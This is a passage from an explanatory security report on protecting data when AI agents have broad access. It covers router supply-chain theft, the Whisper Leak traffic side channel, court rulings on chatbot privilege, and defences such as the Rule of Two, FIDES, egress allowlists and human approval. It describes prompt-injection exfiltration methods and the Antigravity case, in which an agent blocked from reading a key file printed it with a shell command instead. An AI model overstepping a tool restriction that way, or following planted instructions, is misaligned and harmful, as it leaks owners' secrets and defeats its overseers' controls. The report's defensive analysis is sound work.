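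Companies can also run a router on their own servers, which removes one outside company from the path but adds software they have to trust. On 21 October 2026, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a router with 92 million downloads a month. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that the malicious version stole credentials and, where the router had a database, copied all the providers' keys stored there. It was the second such attack on LiteLLM in 2026. The thief didn't need to intercept any requests, because he could use the stolen keys to send his own, billed to the keys' owners.

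### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Encryption hides the words in a message but not its size. Chatbots usually send an answer a few tokens at a time as the model produces it, so someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's wireless network, can see the size and timing of each packet.

In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that guesses a conversation's topic from the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry the model's response. They trained a program to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated conversations, and it was very accurate for most of the 28 models they tested.

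Even an accurate program can struggle to find a rare topic in a large amount of traffic. If there are 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, a program that wrongly flags 1% of the unrelated ones will raise 100 false alarms for each conversation it is looking for. For many models, the researchers could make their program strict enough to avoid false alarms at this ratio, but it then missed at least half of the target conversations.

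That would still be useful to a government looking for people who ask about a banned subject. It wouldn't give a thief the interview notes, because he would learn only the likely topic, not the text. Microsoft reported that it, OpenAI, Mistral and xAI had added protections. One method adds random text of varying length to each part of the answer, which makes the packet sizes less informative.

### Courts and legal confidentiality

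Courts can order a provider to keep or hand over conversations. In May 2025 the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September. In January 2026 a judge upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to give the other side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The lawyers and experts who receive them must follow the court's confidentiality rules, so the conversations don't become public. But a user who had discussed a confidential contract could reasonably object to any outsider reading that conversation.

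A separate legal issue is whether a person can refuse to reveal his own conversations with an AI system. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Two federal trial courts considered these protections in February 2026 and reached different results.

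In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant in a fraud case used a consumer version of Claude to prepare documents about his defence, then shared them with his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the documents. Privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it could collect their conversations and disclose them to others, including the government. The documents weren't work product because the defendant's lawyers hadn't directed him to make them.

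In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a plaintiff representing herself had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and her opponents asked a Michigan court to make her hand over material about this use. The court refused, treating the material as work product. Sharing work product forfeits its protection only if the recipient is an opponent or is likely to pass it to one, and the court regarded ChatGPT as a tool rather than a person.

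Heppner had lawyers who hadn't asked him to use Claude, while Warner was acting as her own lawyer, which helps explain the results. *Heppner* leaves open what would happen if a lawyer told a client to use an AI system, or if the provider's contract promised confidentiality. Neither ruling binds other courts, so other judges may disagree.

Even under *Heppner*, not everything a person types into a chatbot is public. Rakoff decided that prosecutors could use particular documents that agents had seized in a search. He gave strangers no right to obtain the defendant's conversations from Anthropic. A company that wants to keep its legal discussions privileged should still ask its lawyers before anyone puts those discussions into a consumer chatbot, because a court may treat the provider's right to read and disclose them as a reason to deny the privilege.

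## How should an agent with broad read access be set up?

An organisation can decide what an agent may read and where the agent may send it, even though it can't inspect every company that carries its requests or guarantee that the model will ignore every planted instruction. In his advice for the NCSC, David C recommends concentrating on safeguards that contain no language model and restrict what the system can do. These safeguards keep working after an attacker has fooled the model.

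### Sources, writers and exits

Suppose the company that employs the man with the interview notes wants one agent for all its recruiters. It should first list every source the agent could read, who can add text to it, and who is allowed to read it.

| Source | Who can write to it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | That recruiter |
| Folder of applications | Any applicant | All recruiters |
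| Interview notes | Interviewers | Recruiter, hiring manager, department head |
| Salary records | Payroll staff | Recruiter, department head, payroll staff |
| Public web | Anyone | Anyone |

An attacker could plant instructions in the mailbox, the applications or a web page. The interview notes could also contain them, because an interviewer may have pasted in a paragraph from a candidate's CV. The company therefore has to check where the text came from as well as who can open the folder.

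The company also needs to list the ways data can leave the agent. Email and web requests are obvious, but images in answers, calendar invitations and the inputs to tools can carry data too. In September 2025 Willison described an attack on Notion, a note-taking product whose agent had a search tool that accepted full web addresses as well as search terms. A PDF contained hidden instructions to put a client list into a web address and search for that address, which would send the list to the attacker.

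OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, also suggests identifying the most serious action each agent can complete before a person or a separate program has to make another decision. That action is much less serious for an agent that can only draft emails than for one that can send them. An agent's abilities can change without anyone at the company doing anything, because an update may give a read-only connector write access. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

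### How much one successful attack can reach

An invented example shows why the length of the first list matters so much. Suppose each attack has a 0.5% chance of success, and a successful attacker takes everything the agent can reach. If the agent can reach 50,000 records, the average number exposed per attempt is

0.005 × 50,000 = 250.

If the software gives the agent only the 12 records that the task requires, the average is

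0.005 × 12 = 0.06.

A more resistant model would provide the same improvement only if it cut the attack success rate from one in 200 to about one in 830,000. A test of 720 attempts could not confirm a rate that low.

The average also doesn't show how uneven the losses are. Most attempts expose nothing, but a successful one exposes all 50,000 records. Over 200 independent attempts, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting the entire collection. He has the same chance of beating the restricted agent, but each success gives him only 12 records. A real attacker might get less than everything, especially if he can only send the data out slowly. Exposing 12 records can still do great harm if they are sensitive enough.

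### Permissions and credentials

Searching with the requesting user's permissions limits what an agent can reach, but planted text can still cause the agent to misuse those permissions. David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading an applicant's CV could then do only what the applicant could, so it couldn't open the interview notes.

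The rule is easy to understand, but it requires the software to track who wrote each piece of text. It would also prevent the agent from comparing a CV with the notes in a single session, so the company would have to split that task.

Passwords and keys should stay out of the model's context. OpenAI recommends keeping them in a separate service, which issues tokens that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and resource. After the model writes a request to read a calendar, for example, the service checks the request and adds the token. The model never receives the token, so it can't reveal it in an answer, and someone stealing data from the model's host won't find it in the prompt. A manipulated agent can still ask the service to use the token for an attacker's purpose, so the service has to check each action against the task.

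Hiding a key from one tool isn't enough if the agent can read it with another. In the attack on Google's Antigravity, the file-reading tool wouldn't open a file containing cloud keys, so the model printed the file by running a command on the same computer. Willison suggests that if a coding agent must be able to see credentials, they should be for test accounts with strict spending limits.

### Dividing a task between sessions

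Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these three properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Property C is broader than the trifecta's ability to send data out because it also includes actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties and can't move to a new session with a fresh context, Meta requires supervision, such as a person approving the agent's actions.

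The recruiting agent could follow the rule by using two sessions. The first reads the CVs and fills in a form with each applicant's years of experience, qualifications and available dates. It can't access the interview notes or contact anyone. The second reads the forms and the notes and can send invitations, but never receives the CVs. The form should accept only numbers, dates and choices from a list, because instructions planted in a CV could reach the second session through a free-text summary. The drawback is that the second session won't receive any unusual details in a CV that the form doesn't cover.

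*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of separation. The main agent gives each use of a tool to a worker agent with its own context, and the worker can return only data in a fixed format. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions, separation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. Additional checks brought it down to 0.78%, and the rate on a second set of tests was 4.25%. The agent completed 64.36% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% completed by an agent with no defence.

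Fresh contexts help partly because planted text otherwise stays in the context for every later decision. In four-step tasks, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 60.53% of the time when the text arrived in the first step, 15.38% in the second and 5.88% in the third.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. It might browse the web with no private data available, then permanently lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Planted text from the web would still be in the context and could distort the agent's answer, but the agent couldn't send the files anywhere. Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two doesn't prevent false answers or an agent's own mistakes, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

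### Information-flow control

Dividing a task by hand works if someone can plan the stages in advance. For less predictable work, software can track where each piece of text came from and restrict the agent accordingly. Computer scientists developed this method, called information-flow control, in the 1970s for ordinary programs. The software labels every document, and the agent's context takes the strictest label of anything the agent has read. Before each action, a separate program checks whether the recipient has clearance for that label and blocks the action if not.

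Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system of this kind called FIDES, which they built at Microsoft. One of its labels is the set of people who may read a document. When the agent has read documents *d*₁ to *dₖ*, the people who may receive its output are those who may read all of them:

readers(context) = readers(*d*₁) ∩ readers(*d*₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(*dₖ*).

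In the recruiting example, the recruiter, hiring manager and department head can read the interview notes. The recruiter, department head and payroll staff can read the salary records. Once the agent has read both, it may write only to the recruiter and the department head. The software would block an email to the hiring manager even if it didn't mention pay, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the model's words.

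A second label records who could have written the text. The set of possible writers grows as the agent reads more, while the set of permitted readers shrinks. After the agent reads a public web page, anyone might have influenced what it does next. Costa and colleagues give a policy that permits important actions only if everything that influenced them came from trusted writers. This stops planted text from causing such an action, and if it does cause one anyway, the check on readers still limits where the data can go.

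With these checks alone, a single email from a stranger would stop the agent from doing anything important for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing the email outside the main model's context and giving the model a placeholder. If the user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the model can choose the right tool and recipient without reading the emails. If the user wants a summary, a second model reads the emails and writes one, which is also stored behind a placeholder. The second model has no tools, so planted instructions can spoil the summary but can't make that model send anything.

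Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what an email contains. The second model can then answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold instructions, but an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks switched off, it was vulnerable like the other designs, so the protection came from the checks, not the model's judgment. When neither had policy checks, the envelopes and the second model made FIDES 6.3% less useful than a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Both models are now old, but that matters less here than in tests of a model's resistance, because the checks don't depend on the wording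 of an attack. They do need correct labels, so if someone marks the folder of applications as trusted, FIDES will let the CVs influence important actions.

CaMeL is an earlier design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. David C calls it one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that CaMeL keeps the sequence of actions separate from the data they use, so that outside text has little influence over what the agent does. Like FIDES, it gives untrusted text to a model that can't use tools. Wen and colleagues say that only structured results that pass a policy check go back to the planning model. They count CaMeL among the designs that trade flexibility for security, which is a drawback when an agent has to change its plan because of something it reads.

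The same method can protect against people who talk to an agent directly. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent instructed to check every requester's identity and get consent before sharing personal data. Attacks that the instructions were designed to resist obtained 1.9–3.0% of the protected items, while three new attacks obtained 43.8–75.6%. In one, the attacker invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, which the agent didn't recognise as a request for information. In another, the attacker asked it to clean up a list of true and false records, and learned which were true from the ones it refused to delete.

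Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which labels the protected records by owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the agent thinks privacy is at stake. It limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of items. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the most useful of the other defences. FlowSeal uses a language model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, but that model doesn't see the attacker's conversation. The researchers did not design FlowSeal to stop prompt injection.

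Information-flow control has other limits. FIDES restricts the data that an agent sends, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may learn something from its decisions. Preventing this would mean banning almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything confidential. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing systems also add substantial running time, which makes them less practical for agents that have to respond quickly.

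### Fixed rules on exits

A company that can't install a full system of labels can still restrict egress, meaning every channel through which an agent can send data outside the system. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared ways to do this. They put secret data in the context of a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and asked it to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. They tested each defence 30 times.

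| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of permitted domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |

Blocking by domain worked even though the attacker had fooled the model every time. Thirty runs are enough to show this, since a strict list blocks every domain not on it, however the attacker words his text. The block on suspicious-looking addresses is less convincing, because it looked for signs such as the word "collect" and an attacker can choose another word.

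The study also tested two filters that inspect outgoing data, and nothing got out with either of them. But with one filter, the agent never tried to send anything, so the filter had nothing to block. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided addresses the filter would catch. That would require the model to know about the filter, and they don't explain how it could.

The results for instructions and tags probably don't apply to the newest models. Qwen2.5 7B is small, and the researchers deliberately made the attacker's job easy by placing the secret in plain view with few other instructions. In their larger set of 480 trials without these defences, 88.1% of attacks succeeded, and in 95% of those the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. A company that checks only what its agent writes to users would therefore miss most such leaks.

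A list of permitted domains doesn't protect data if an attacker can receive it through one of them, as the attacks through Salesforce's expired domain and Anthropic's own API showed. Where possible, the rule should name the account that may receive data as well as the domain.

OpenAI offers this kind of restriction as a setting called Lockdown Mode. It introduced the setting in February 2026 for people who need protection against advanced threats and was extending it to personal accounts by June, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026). With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so a request no longer reaches a server that the attacker controls, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. It also can't fetch images from the web or download files, and Deep Research and agent mode don't work.

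Even in Lockdown Mode, planted instructions can enter the context through an uploaded file or a stored web page and make an answer wrong. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex or whether OpenAI may train on the conversation. In company-managed workspaces, it also doesn't switch off every connected app, so administrators have to decide which apps to allow. OpenAI advises against any action whose effects an outsider might see, even in a trusted app.

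Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgment. He also inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker.

### Human approval

Asking a person to approve each action is a common fallback when a task needs all three parts of the trifecta in the same session. Anthropic tested this on 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check, would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

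Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They also added little to auto mode's automatic check, which blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and would have allowed only six that they refused. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were in a study, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But its figures from ordinary use support the result, with users approving 97% of permission requests. Auto mode did far better than the testers, but it would still have let 116 dangerous commands through.

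People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, though many probably do so because they want different work done. It makes sense for an agent to ask for approval rarely, when data is about to leave the system, and to show the exact data and recipient. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

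### The provider, canaries and logs

None of these controls protects a request after it reaches the companies that run the model. Given the Dragos study, a direct contract with a major provider is the cautious choice for a company that can't run its own model. The contract should rule out training on the company's data and keep storage as short as possible. A company that needs a router should specify which hosts it can use instead of letting it choose the cheapest. Running a model on the company's own computers removes the outside hosts, but an agent on those computers can still follow instructions in an applicant's CV.

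Canaries can reveal a leak that other controls missed. The company could add an invented candidate to the interview notes, with an email address that appears nowhere else, and put a fake cloud key in a shared folder. If a message arrives at that address or someone tries the key, the company knows which source leaked. As in the Dragos study, a lack of alerts wouldn't prove that nobody had read the notes.

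*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking documents so that an AI service can recognise them on arrival. The mark is an identifier hidden in invisible characters or in the choice of words, and it survives copying and pasting. Older canary documents send an alert over the network when someone opens them, which fails if the AI service keeps only the text. In the paper's tests, a filter recovered every mark after ordinary handling and routine cleaning, and it recovered the strongest version of the mark 97% of the time after deliberate attempts to remove it. But the AI provider has to run the filter, so a company can't set this up alone.

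Logs help because attackers usually need several attempts. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may be the first sign that someone is refining an attack. He suggests the log may need to include everything the model receives and produces. That would create another copy of the interview notes, the problem Harang described. OpenAI's guide suggests recording who started the task, which agent acted, what it did, where it sent data and what changed, with sensitive content removed or kept to a minimum. If investigators need the full text, the company can store it separately for a short time and let only people who could open the original documents read it.

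When something leaks, the company has to both stop the agent and cancel any tokens it obtained. Another service may still hold a valid token after the agent stops, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already in progress. The company should also replace every password or key that was in an affected context. Thieves tried some of the keys in the Dragos study within hours, so staff should practise these steps before they need them.

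### Three policies compared

An organisation could choose a general policy for the data its agents read instead of deciding case by case. The table compares three.

| Policy | Protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everything the model touches as public | Complete for data that the company therefore never gives to a model | Agents can't work with anything confidential |
| Treat data as disclosed to everyone who can write to the context or receive its output | Limits who can get the data, if the lists of writers and exits are complete | Staff time, slower agents and some lost tasks |
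| Rely on the model's resistance | Stops most attacks on the best current models, but sets no limit on the damage when one works | Almost nothing |

Treating everything a model touches as public makes most sense for a small amount of data whose disclosure would be disastrous, such as the names of protected witnesses. Keeping those names away from every model needs no specialist staff, and it still works if someone has mislabelled a folder, overlooked a way for data to leave or broken into a host. David C says similarly of whole systems that a task may be unsuitable for a language model if its owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

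However, applying the policy to all confidential data may send people to less secure tools. For example, an employee might paste a contract into a personal account, where the ban doesn't protect it. OpenAI's guide warns that controls can push people toward less secure tools when they obstruct ordinary work. Raz and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Cyberhaven that 34.8% of the data workers submitted to AI tools was sensitive.

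The policy based on writers and recipients takes more work, but it can show a company what to change. If the recruiting agent reads applicants' emails and can send messages freely, the company should assume that any applicant can get everything the agent can reach. The company probably wouldn't accept that for salary records, so it has to remove either the agent's access to them or its ability to send messages freely. The recipients also include the model's host and anyone who can open the logs. This policy can be too cautious, since an applicant who plants instructions learns nothing if the agent has no way to send him data. Some excess caution is reasonable, though, because researchers have often found ways to get data out that the designers missed. For an agent with broad access, this policy has the best evidence, because the separation, labels and rules on outgoing data all reduced leaks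 even when the attacker had already fooled a model.

Relying on the model is easiest to justify when the agent can reach little of value, or when a task needs all three parts of the trifecta and moves too fast for a person to supervise. In the Trajectory Labs test, the newest Claude models in auto mode resisted every fixed attack, and auto mode's check also caught far more dangerous commands than people did. This protection barely reduces the agent's usefulness, and it improves whenever the company adopts a more resistant model. It's worth having in every agent, but it shouldn't be the only defence for one that can read 50,000 records, because a single successful attack could expose them all.
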